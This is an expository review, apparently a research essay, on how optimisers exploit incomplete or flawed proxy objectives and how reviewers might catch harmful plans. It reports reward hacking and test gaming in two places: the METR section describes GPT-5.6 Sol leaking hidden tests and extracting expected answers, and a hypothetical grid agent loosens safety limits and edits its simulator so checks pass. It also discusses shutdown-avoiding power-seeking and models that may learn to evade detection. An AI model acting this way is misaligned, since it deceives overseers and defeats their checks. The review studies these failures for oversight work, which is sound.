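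| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the system's ordinary answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.88, and the average quality is 0.74. Of the three possible answers, C has the highest score but the lowest quality. C is so rare in ordinary use that it barely affects these statistics, but choosing the highest-scoring of ten answers produces C 18% of the time, and choosing from a hundred produces it 87% of the time.

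### What happens to the attributes an objective omits

So far the planner has picked from a list. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a machine that keeps changing the world to raise its score. In the paper's model, the world consists of several attributes, each with a minimum value, and people want more of each. A cost function rises with every attribute, and a state is feasible only if its cost is within a limit, so eventually raising one attribute requires lowering another. The machine's score rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

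They prove in Theorem 1 that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective is at its minimum there. Otherwise the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that is in the objective, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is their sum, and a state is feasible if the squares of the four add up to at most 100. Suppose each attribute has a minimum of zero, the starting values are 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the objective is revenue plus quality. One possible path is as follows.

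| Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the incomplete objective raises total value to 20, the highest possible. By the time the objective reaches 14, that whole gain is gone. The last step raises the objective by only 0.14 but destroys what is left of diversity and well-being. Someone who watched only the objective would see steady improvement.

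The final state in this example is bad but not terrible. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the outcome can get arbitrarily bad. For any level of value u, consider the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and have a value of at least u, ignoring the minimums. The condition is that this set is compact for every u, meaning that it is bounded and includes its edges. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that exceeds the cost limit or is worth less than u. The theorem says that this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete objective, pushed to its limit, brings total value down to u or below whenever some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

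Among the states worth at least u, one has the highest objective. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the machine can reduce it further from that state and raise the objective. The new state has a higher objective than any state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. The same is true of every state with an even higher objective.

The philosopher Sven Neth has a simpler example that shows the role of the minimum. States have two attributes, x and y, and are feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Total value is x + y, but the machine maximises only x. If the minimum of y is 0, the machine ends with x at 4.25 and a total value of 4.25. If the minimum is −10, x rises to 4.32 and total value falls to −5.7. If it is −100, total value falls to −95.7, because the machine has lowered y by 100 to raise x by less than 0.1.

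The compactness condition is plausible wherever returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources required. The condition holds if value and resource use each add up across attributes, sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, and the resources needed for an extra unit never become negligible.

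People can also use sensitivity to reduce the problem, by putting the most sensitive attributes in the objective and updating the choice as levels change. In the recommendation example, sensitivity equals 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so revenue and quality are the right attributes to put in the objective. When all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities are equal. Past that point, diversity and well-being are more sensitive, and people should switch to them or stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that choosing the most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement as long as people update the choice often enough and the machine wastes nothing. If it may waste things, it can destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the objective, and the safest policy is to switch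 it off at once. They also show that an incomplete objective is harmless if the machine keeps every omitted attribute constant, though they admit that such a machine is hard to build when the set of omitted attributes is large and unknown.

### Does the result depend on the kind of proxy?

Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the model covers only proxies that omit some attributes and take the rest from the true goal. People also use proxies that include every attribute but combine them too simply, such as an unweighted sum of things that deserve different weights, and stand-ins that correlate with the goal but aren't part of it. Neth shows that Theorem 1 extends to stand-ins, because its proof requires only that the proxy rises with whatever it contains. If people care only about x and the machine maximises y, x still ends up at its minimum, however the two were correlated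 before.

Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the minimums are low enough. In his two-attribute example with minimums of zero, a machine that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 raises the total value from 4 to 4.25. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, and a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

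He proposes a condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. If the condition holds, Theorem 1 implies that a machine that reaches the best state according to its proxy leaves people worse off than before. A reviewer might be able to judge whether the condition holds without an exact measure of value, since it only compares states as better or worse.

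Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the recommendation example, a state with well-being at zero and the other three attributes at 5.77 has a total value of 17.3, more than the starting value of 16, so well-being doesn't satisfy the condition. Diversity doesn't either, for the same reason. But maximising revenue and quality drives well-being and diversity to zero together, and the total falls from 16 to 14.1. A reviewer should therefore ask how bad it would be to lose all the omitted attributes together, as well as each one separately.

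Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that respond to every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that when the feasible states are bounded, for any efficient state, some proxy rises with every attribute and peaks at that state or arbitrarily close to it. Optimising the worst such proxy therefore leads to the least valuable efficient state. In their example, a restaurant's AI system optimises a proxy that rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet one such proxy still leads the system to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

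Including an attribute in the proxy protects it only if its weight is roughly right. In the recommendation example, if the proxy gives revenue twice the weight of each of the other three attributes, the machine ends at a total value of 18.9, close to the best possible. If it gives revenue a hundred times the weight, the total is 10.3. That is worse than the 14.1 that results from omitting two attributes, and close to the 10 of the least valuable efficient states, which put everything into a single attribute.

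Cross and colleagues use their railway example for a separate result, about proxies that are exactly right in most situations. A system controls two switches at a junction where two trains are arriving. Each train can go straight on or turn, and they crash if both turn.

| Setting | Value to people | Value under the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
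| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three settings out of four, but a system that maximises it crashes the trains. In general, if there are finitely many states and people regard none of them as perfect, some proxy that is wrong about only one state leads to the worst outcome when maximised. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so a test that tolerates errors on even 0.1% of them can let such a proxy through. If states vary continuously, any test that tolerates errors on a small share of states will let some such proxy through, because the proxy's peak at the worst state can be extremely narrow.

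These theorems show that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues describe the narrow peak as not particularly natural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating how likely a bad proxy is would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce, and they leave that open. For a score-maximising planner, this is a serious gap in the argument, but it matters less if a hostile planner can influence which proxy the reviewer uses.

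### Rewarding means as if they were ends

People value many things because they lead to something else, so a proxy is likely to give those things credit by mistake. This can encourage a machine to keep collecting them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a little credit can have this effect.

In their example, a machine moves among three states. Each step in the ordinary state is worth 0, each step in the preparatory state is worth −1, and each step in the goal state is worth a large amount, say 20. Suppose a machine trying to move from the ordinary state to the preparatory state succeeds on average once in a hundred steps. From the preparatory state it can stay or go to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the ordinary state. A machine that always moves on takes 102 steps per round on average and scores 20 − 1 = 19, or about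 0.19 per step.

Now suppose the proxy gives the preparatory state a reward of 1 instead of a cost of 1, because people are glad to see the machine get there. Under the proxy, moving on earns 21 per round, or 0.21 per step, while staying in the preparatory state earns 1 per step. A machine that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever. People lose 1 per step, the worst possible average, even though the proxy gives the other two states their correct values and ranks the goal far above everything else.

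Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing between means and ends, however slight, has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again. They identify a setting as vulnerable when the machine can't visit the most valuable states often but can visit some useful, unrewarding state without limit.

The video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, had both features. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on it with a learned reward that gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system rewarded for each successful minute might never move on,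 since a cured patient would stop coming.

A machine that learns from people's choices can easily make this error. Someone who compares two short episodes will often prefer the one that ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. The usual learning method takes that preference to mean that the position is valuable in itself. Reviewers can make the same error without any machine learning. The numbers of inspections completed and staff trained are useful to track in ordinary years, but a planner can raise the number of inspections by sending inspectors to the same safe plant every week.

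### How much must an objective specify?

If small errors can do so much harm, one might ask how much information an objective needs to be safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound for objectives that judge only outcomes. Outcomes have true values between −1 and 1, and a catastrophe is an expected value below a safety threshold V†. Let b be a small number that reflects how well a highly capable system does, by people's standards, when it pursues an objective unrelated to what people want. (It is the mean of the true value in that case plus half its standard deviation.) Let p be the greatest probability with which such a system could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. A safe objective must then carry at least

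(1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about people's preferences.

The factor in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p arises because people write the objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. If any given outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the objective needs roughly a million safe outcomes near the top of its ranking so that at least one is likely to be attainable.

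With V† = 0.5 and b = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If p is one in a billion, it needs half a gigabyte, which is a lot of information to give about one's preferences but still feasible. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by assuming that singling out one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the objective must cover millions or billions of such outcomes. For the bracket to reach one terabyte at the same threshold, b would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. The theorem is sound, but nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether the bound is large.

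The bound also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A reviewer who relies on tracked variables assumes the opposite, for example that two outcomes with the same number of deaths are about equally bad. A second theorem covers groups of outcomes with the same value, where p is the probability that the system can reach a given group. If a capable system could nearly always reach the group "no more than ten deaths", 1/p would be close to 1 and the bound would be about four bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping helps little, but they assume that either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. That is reasonable for nearly identical outcomes but much less so for a broad group. As with the value equivalence bound, much depends on how many separate concerns people have.

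One example of a catastrophe is close to a reviewer's situation. A utility company asks a coding agent to maintain its power grid software and judges the agent by the number of outages and by regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent reduces outages by loosening the limits, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Both tracked variables look excellent while the risk of a huge blackout grows. An incompetent agent could not have done this, because nobody would have accepted its changes.

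The same work has a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns a system that stays close to a harmless baseline policy and departs from it only when the proxy reward justifies doing so. Unless all the best baseline policies are equally good in practice, a proxy can carry as little information as you like and still make such a system do better than the baseline, provided the pressure to optimise is weak enough. This result also shows only that such a proxy and level of pressure exist, not how to find them.

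Neth suggests a practical version, which is to stop optimising when things start getting worse. In the recommendation example, that would mean stopping at a total value of 20. But someone has to notice that total value is falling while the objective is still rising, which is hard if the damage is delayed or has other possible causes. Theorem 1 describes only the end of the process and gives no rate, so it doesn't show how long people have before the proxy turns harmful.

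### Targets and limits

Most of these results concern a machine that maximises a proxy. A reviewer usually sets a limit on a tracked variable instead, and rejects plans that cross it. Once a plan is within a limit on deaths, for example, that limit requires nothing more of the planner.

In the recommendation example, suppose the planner's own objective is to maximise revenue plus quality, and the reviewer approves only plans that meet minimum levels for certain attributes. In the model, each requirement has the same effect as raising that attribute's minimum. By Theorem 1, the planner therefore drives each attribute omitted from its objective down to the required level, or to zero if there is no requirement.

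| What the reviewer requires | Total value of the planner's choice |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.1 |
| Revenue of at least 4 | 14.1 |
| Well-being of at least 4 | 17.0 |
| Well-being and diversity of at least 4 each | 19.7 |

Two simple requirements recover nearly all the value, though neither requires the ideal level of 5. A requirement on revenue achieves nothing, because the planner would have met it anyway. The variables worth tracking are the ones the planner can sacrifice to better meet its objective, so a reviewer who knows something about that objective can track fewer variables.

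A hostile planner could meet the last pair of requirements with revenue and quality at zero, for a total value of 8. No passing plan can have a lower total, since neither revenue nor quality can fall below zero. A reviewer who could measure all four attributes and require at least 4 of each would guarantee a total of at least 16, the starting value, whatever the planner wanted.

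## What have experiments with planners and optimisers found?

The theorems on proxies show that a search can find plans that a coarse model overrates, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. Experiments with game-playing programs, simulated robots, evolved circuits and a recent language model give some idea.

### Planning with three predicted quantities

The most impressive case for a coarse model is MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level by searching through possible continuations, using the exact rules to work out where each move leads. MuZero is not given the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues trained it to predict only three things about each move it considers: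 the immediate reward, the value of the resulting position (roughly, who will win) and the moves a search would favour from there. Its internal state does not have to match the board, or even contain enough information to reconstruct it.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, yet with up to ten seconds per move it still did as well as a program searching with a perfect model. This suggests that longer searches don't always expose a model's errors. In the Atari games, the benefit of extra search levelled off at around 100 simulated continuations per move, "perhaps because of greater model inaccuracy".

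A reviewer can't expect results quite as good as MuZero's. A game has a single fixed objective, the score. MuZero also plays the moves its search selects and trains on the results, so if it overrates a move, it loses games and learns to rate the move lower. Someone who approves a one-off plan for a power grid can't learn from repeated attempts in this way. And although MuZero predicts few quantities, it computes them from a large internal state that has no agreed meaning. Its success shows that a planner can ignore most of the detail in a game, but not that a person could do the same job with five variables on a page.

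### How far can anyone trust MuZero's model?

MuZero could play well with a poor model, since by the end of training it chooses good moves with hardly any search. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, therefore tested the model separately. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and compared the models' predictions with the true dynamics. For a sequence of h actions, the error is

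|(r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1)) − (u₀ + γu₁ + … + γ^(h−1) u_(h−1))|,

where the r's are the rewards the actions really earn, the u's are the rewards the model predicts and γ is the discount factor.

They first tested the easiest case, each agent's own current behaviour. Errors were close to zero over a few steps but grew with the horizon, up to the longest they tested (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout), which was also the length the models had trained on. So although the models were trained for value equivalence, meaning correct values for a given set of plans, they did not fully achieve it even for the behaviour that supplied their training data.

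He and his colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern held in all three games and seemed to strengthen with training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

Most unlikely sequences are bad play, so a model's errors about them might do little harm. The researchers therefore also saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the agent's behaviour at another. Every model was most accurate about its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the later, better policies. The pattern was less clear in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

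Using an early model to judge a later policy is much like reviewing a more capable planner's plan with a model based on existing practice. The plan may look unfamiliar because it is better than anything tried before, which is when the reviewer's model is least reliable. But the experiments measured the size of the models' errors and not their direction, so we can't tell whether the models overrated or underrated unfamiliar plans. A reviewer who underrates such plans rejects good ones and loses their benefits, but this is much safer than approving bad ones.

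The last experiment used the learned models in a search. Normally MuZero's search favours moves that its learned policy already considers promising. He and colleagues removed this guidance, so that the search treated all moves alike, and estimated the value of positions by random play inside the model. The search still worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true dynamics, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the learned policy guided the search, the search did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. Further analysis of Cart Pole suggested that the policy helped by keeping the search among familiar actions, where the model's errors were smaller.

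These experiments used small games without randomness, and He and colleagues warn against extending the conclusions to models trained in other ways. The search test was also harder than MuZero's usual work. In Lunar Lander, the model had to look up to 128 steps ahead after training on stretches of ten, without the value estimates MuZero normally uses for the distant future. The failure is therefore better evidence about searches that rely on the model alone than about MuZero as people use it.

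### Searches that go on too long

Work from 2026 examines visual world models, neural networks that turn a camera image into a list of numbers and predict how the list will change if a robot takes certain actions. A planner then looks for actions whose predicted result is as close as possible to a picture of the goal. A common planner, the cross-entropy method, tries several hundred random action sequences, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, draws new ones like them and repeats.

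Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran such a planner and carried out its current plan in a simulator after every round. In a task called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door to reach a goal in the next room. The planner solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, but only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the planner's usual 30 rounds. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

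The researchers also measured how much of the predicted difference in cost between two candidate plans carried over to the true cost. At round 10, 85% did. By round 20 only 44% did, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's mistakes. Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved earlier in planning, but the other six lost at most 8%.

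On Wall, the cause was a simple error in the data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, while the recorded positions showed it moving one. The model learned both, but its score on the usual accuracy check looked normal, so a reviewer who checked it against ordinary records would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The planner found plans with oversized actions that worked only according to the wrong positions. When Tian and colleagues corrected the labels and trained the model further, success rose to 82%, and the planner failed on only 5% of the problems it had solved before.

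A reviewer could not easily have spotted the bad plans from the predictions either. Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores, measuring how often each rated a failing plan as more suspicious than a working one. On Wall, scores based on the prediction did so between 47% and 56% of the time, which is about chance. The planner had chosen every plan because its predicted ending looked right, so the failing plans looked right too.

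A consistency check worked better. A small separate network estimates which actions would lead from each predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions differ from those estimates. This raised success on Wall to 76% without correcting the labels, compared with 61% for penalising disagreement among five world models. The comparison matters for designs such as davidad's, which judge a plan by a range of models, because models that learn from the same faulty records tend to share the fault. The consistency check did not significantly improve planners that already worked well, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%. It also wasn't tested against a planner designed to defeat it. Tian and colleagues note that people trying to fool image classifiers have found ways around detectors and defences.

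### Was it the search or the model?

A planner can also fail because its search never finds a good plan. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated this cause from poor scoring by using the planner's own model to score a solution they knew to work. If that solution scores higher than everything the planner tried, the search caused the failure. Otherwise, the model scored a failing plan at least as high as a working one.

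In PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, 29 of 34 failures with one world model and 23 of 28 with another came from the search. Searching four times as much raised the number of successes with the first model from 62 to 70 out of 96. In Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, all 67 of that model's failures came from the model. Four times as much searching lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43. (With the second model they rose from 27 to 34, which could easily be chance.)

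The planner's trouble in Metaworld came from its model's predictions, not from what it measured. When Jia and colleagues calculated the distance to the goal from what actually happened, it ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time. When they calculated it from the model's predictions, it did so 54% of the time. A reviewer could have the same problem with a well-chosen tracked variable. Deaths may be the right thing to count after a plan has run, even if the coarse model's forecast of deaths under that plan is worthless.

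Jia and colleagues attributed 19 of 25 failures on Wall to the search. This finding and that of Tian and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because a model may rank the ideal path above everything else and still rank a bad plan above the adequate one that the search found earlier.

A calculation in *Search or Scoring?* helps explain why the results differ so much between tasks. It applies the earlier limit for the best of N draws from a bell curve to the model's errors. If the candidates are about equally good in reality and the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the best-looking candidate looks better than it is by about

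σ√(2 ln N).

Going from the 9,000 candidates of a typical PushT search to 36,000 raises this figure only from 4.3σ to 4.6σ, whereas doubling the model's error doubles it. The formula assumes a fixed list of candidates, but a planner that keeps drawing new plans near the best-scoring ones so far, as the cross-entropy method does, can move further into the region where the model is wrong.

To test the role of model error directly, Jia and colleagues left PushT unchanged and stored the model's internal numbers with less and less precision. They compared two ways of using recordings of successful behaviour. One started the planner's search from recorded actions and used the model to choose from there. The other averaged the 30 most relevant recordings without using the model. The table gives the results for the first world model. The causes of failure come from 32 development tasks, and the successes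 come from 96 new ones.

| Precision of the model | Planner's failures caused by the model | Successes when the model chooses | Successes without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 86 | 53 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 57 | 53 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 44 | 53 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 6 | 53 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 0 | 53 |

A good model is worth using, but a sufficiently bad one is worse than copying what people did before. In Metaworld, averaging recordings solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while using the model to choose among the same recordings solved at most 87, although averaging also relied on knowing where the robot's hand should end up. Staying close to familiar behaviour helps for the same reason that MuZero's learned policy helps its search. *Back on Track* (2026), which describes a robot planner that searches near its usual policy's actions, reports that this reduces the exploitation of model errors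 but does not eliminate it. However, such a planner will miss plans very different from past practice, and finding those plans may be the reason to have a powerful planner.

Some of the recent evidence is weaker or points the other way. *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) reported 9, 8 and 7 successes out of 16 when one planning decision was given 4, 8 and 12 rounds of improvement, but every change occurred in a single scene. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the model's gradients, which might be expected to find its errors faster, with planners that sample at random. Predicted reward exceeded actual reward by about 2 points for all of them, with only small differences between methods. An equal overestimate for every plan doesn't change their ranking, but it could lead a reviewer who approves anything above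 a fixed score to approve plans whose true score is below it.

### Circuits that used more than their wiring diagram

All these planners searched inside a model, so they found the model's errors. A search that tries things out in the physical world can instead find real effects that the model leaves out.

The standard example is in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), by Adrian Thompson, an engineer at the University of Sussex. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, using a 10 × 10 corner of a chip that software can rewire and no clock or outside components. Many people thought this impossible, because each cell reacts within nanoseconds and the tones are about five orders of magnitude slower. A program started with fifty random designs, each a string of 1,800 bits. It loaded each design onto the real chip, measured how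 differently the circuit responded to the two tones, and bred the next fifty from the better designs with random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

Thompson then worked out which parts of the chip mattered. He traced the wired paths to the output and found that they included only about half of the cells and wires. He also held cells at constant values to see which he could disable without harm, and found that the circuit needed 32. Some of those had no wired path to the output. Disabling one of them severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

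The wiring diagram is the coarse model here, and those cells are a pathway it omits. A reviewer working from the diagram would have judged them irrelevant. The diagram is normally reliable because human designers avoid arrangements in which transistors stop behaving like simple logic gates. The breeding program had no rule against such arrangements and selected circuits only by their output.

The circuit depended on conditions that nobody had specified. It worked perfectly at the temperatures that occurred during the experiment, a 10°C range centred on about 31°C. At 43.0°C and 23.5°C, its output began to flicker for one of the tones. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the design that had been best lost about 7% of its score. Another design was within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He proposed testing each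 candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, but warned that this might not succeed because nobody can test every combination.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a circuit that oscillated at 25 kHz, using ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Of 20 runs, 10 produced one. To get the process started, the scoring also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably themselves. They used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn good scores.

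The genuine oscillators also depended on their surroundings. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and some circuits stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was connected, because current flowed to ground through it. When the experimenters added the oscilloscope to a simulation as a simple resistance, the simulated circuit worked. The oscillators, however, failed to oscillate in simulation even after the experimenters added all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit. A coarse model is easy to repair once somebody has identified the missing pathway, but a reviewer may not know where to look for it.

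Bird and Layzell argue that a search inside a simulation cannot discover new interactions, because the simulation contains only those its designer included. A planner that gets all its information from a reviewed world model would have the same limitation, which counts in favour of designs like davidad's. A planner that learns by acting in the world could discover interactions that its designers left out. Doing so takes little intelligence, since the breeding programs in the circuit experiments found such effects by trial and error, without any understanding of electronics.

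### A test score that depends on the scoring rule

Evaluators of AI systems now face a similar problem. In June 2026 the nonprofit METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR summarises the results as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon is not how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

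The tracked variable is whether a submission passes, and GPT-5.6 Sol often found ways to pass without doing the task as intended. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up, and its estimate for the model depends almost entirely on how cheating is counted.

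| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Any cheating that METR missed would raise the figure. Discarding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also suspects that the wording of its prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat.

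METR still concluded, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the published post, though METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

If METR's usual rule is right, someone who saw only the passes would have overestimated the model's horizon by a factor of at least 24. METR could correct for this because it had detected so many of the shortcuts. METR is somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, and writes that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to evade detection.

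## Can harm be caught by tracking money, materials and system access?

METR could correct its estimate because its staff knew what cheating on a coding test looks like, but someone reviewing a plan for a power grid has no complete list of the ways it could go wrong. The reviewer can instead track the resources the plan uses. Harmful plans vary widely in their details, but many need money, scarce materials or access to systems that somebody controls, and a few resources are easier to track than thousands of possible harms.

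### Why a few resources might be enough

The argument doesn't require the reviewer to forecast harm. Let r(p) be the amount of a resource that plan p uses, and suppose that no plan can do more than a certain amount of harm h without using at least r* of it:

if harm(p) > h, then r(p) ≥ r*.

Any plan that uses less than r* therefore does at most h harm, whatever its purpose. This bound holds even against a hostile planner because it limits what the planner can do. A group that needs several kilograms of plutonium for a bomb but can get only a few grams can't build one, however good its design. With several resources, the bound holds only if every seriously harmful plan needs a large amount of at least one resource that the reviewer tracks.

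The rule works in only one direction, since a plan above the limit may be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan in a thousand is harmful, and that 90% of harmful plans and 50% of harmless ones spend a lot of money. Only about one in 556 of the high-spending plans is then harmful, so high spending is a reason to look more closely but hardly a reason to reject a plan. The other 10% of harmful plans get through, because harmful plans in this example usually, but not always, need a lot of money.

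### Do most goals call for the same resources?

The best-known formal argument that plans with different aims will seek the same resources comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is the sense in which money is power. For a state s in a Markov decision process,

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)],

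where R is a reward function, V*_R(s) is the most total reward an agent can get starting from s, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front turns a total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever, for example because somebody has switched it off, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With n such states, its power is n/(n + 1), so an agent with nine to choose from has a power of 0.9. Money and access increase an agent's power by letting it reach more states.

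Turner and colleagues prove that if the options behind one choice include a copy of the options behind another, most reward functions favour the choice with more options. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least half of the ways to shuffle its rewards among states favour the larger set. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to three quarters for avoiding shutdown in a small example. If an agent could stay permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, shuffling four different rewards among them would give being switched off the highest reward only a quarter of the time. With a million such states, this would happen one time in a million.

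The theorem assumes finitely many states, an agent that finds the best possible policy, and an environment with the required symmetry. It also counts every shuffle equally, although developers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible, and they leave extending the result to learned policies for future work.

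Even if all these assumptions held, the theorem would show only that most goals favour keeping options open. The bottleneck argument also requires every seriously harmful plan to use a lot of some tracked resource. Cancelling maintenance across the fleet of plants is a counterexample. It needs no special materials and no access beyond what managers already have, so a reviewer who tracked resources would see only that the plan saves money.

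### Harms that need few resources

Cancelling maintenance is one of many harms that cost almost nothing because the dangerous thing already exists. Others include publishing a secret, deleting the only copy of a record and loosening a safety limit. To cover them, a reviewer has to track access to particular things, such as safety settings, as well as total amounts. Treating low spending as good in itself would make matters worse, and would again treat a means as an end.

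Something that spreads by itself can start small and grow using other people's resources. If a harmful program starts on one computer, and each infected computer infects one new computer a day, it will be on about a million computers after 20 days, though its author paid for only one. A reviewer who cut the starting number from two computers to one would delay the outbreak by only one day. For harms like this, the rate of spread matters much more than the initial budget.

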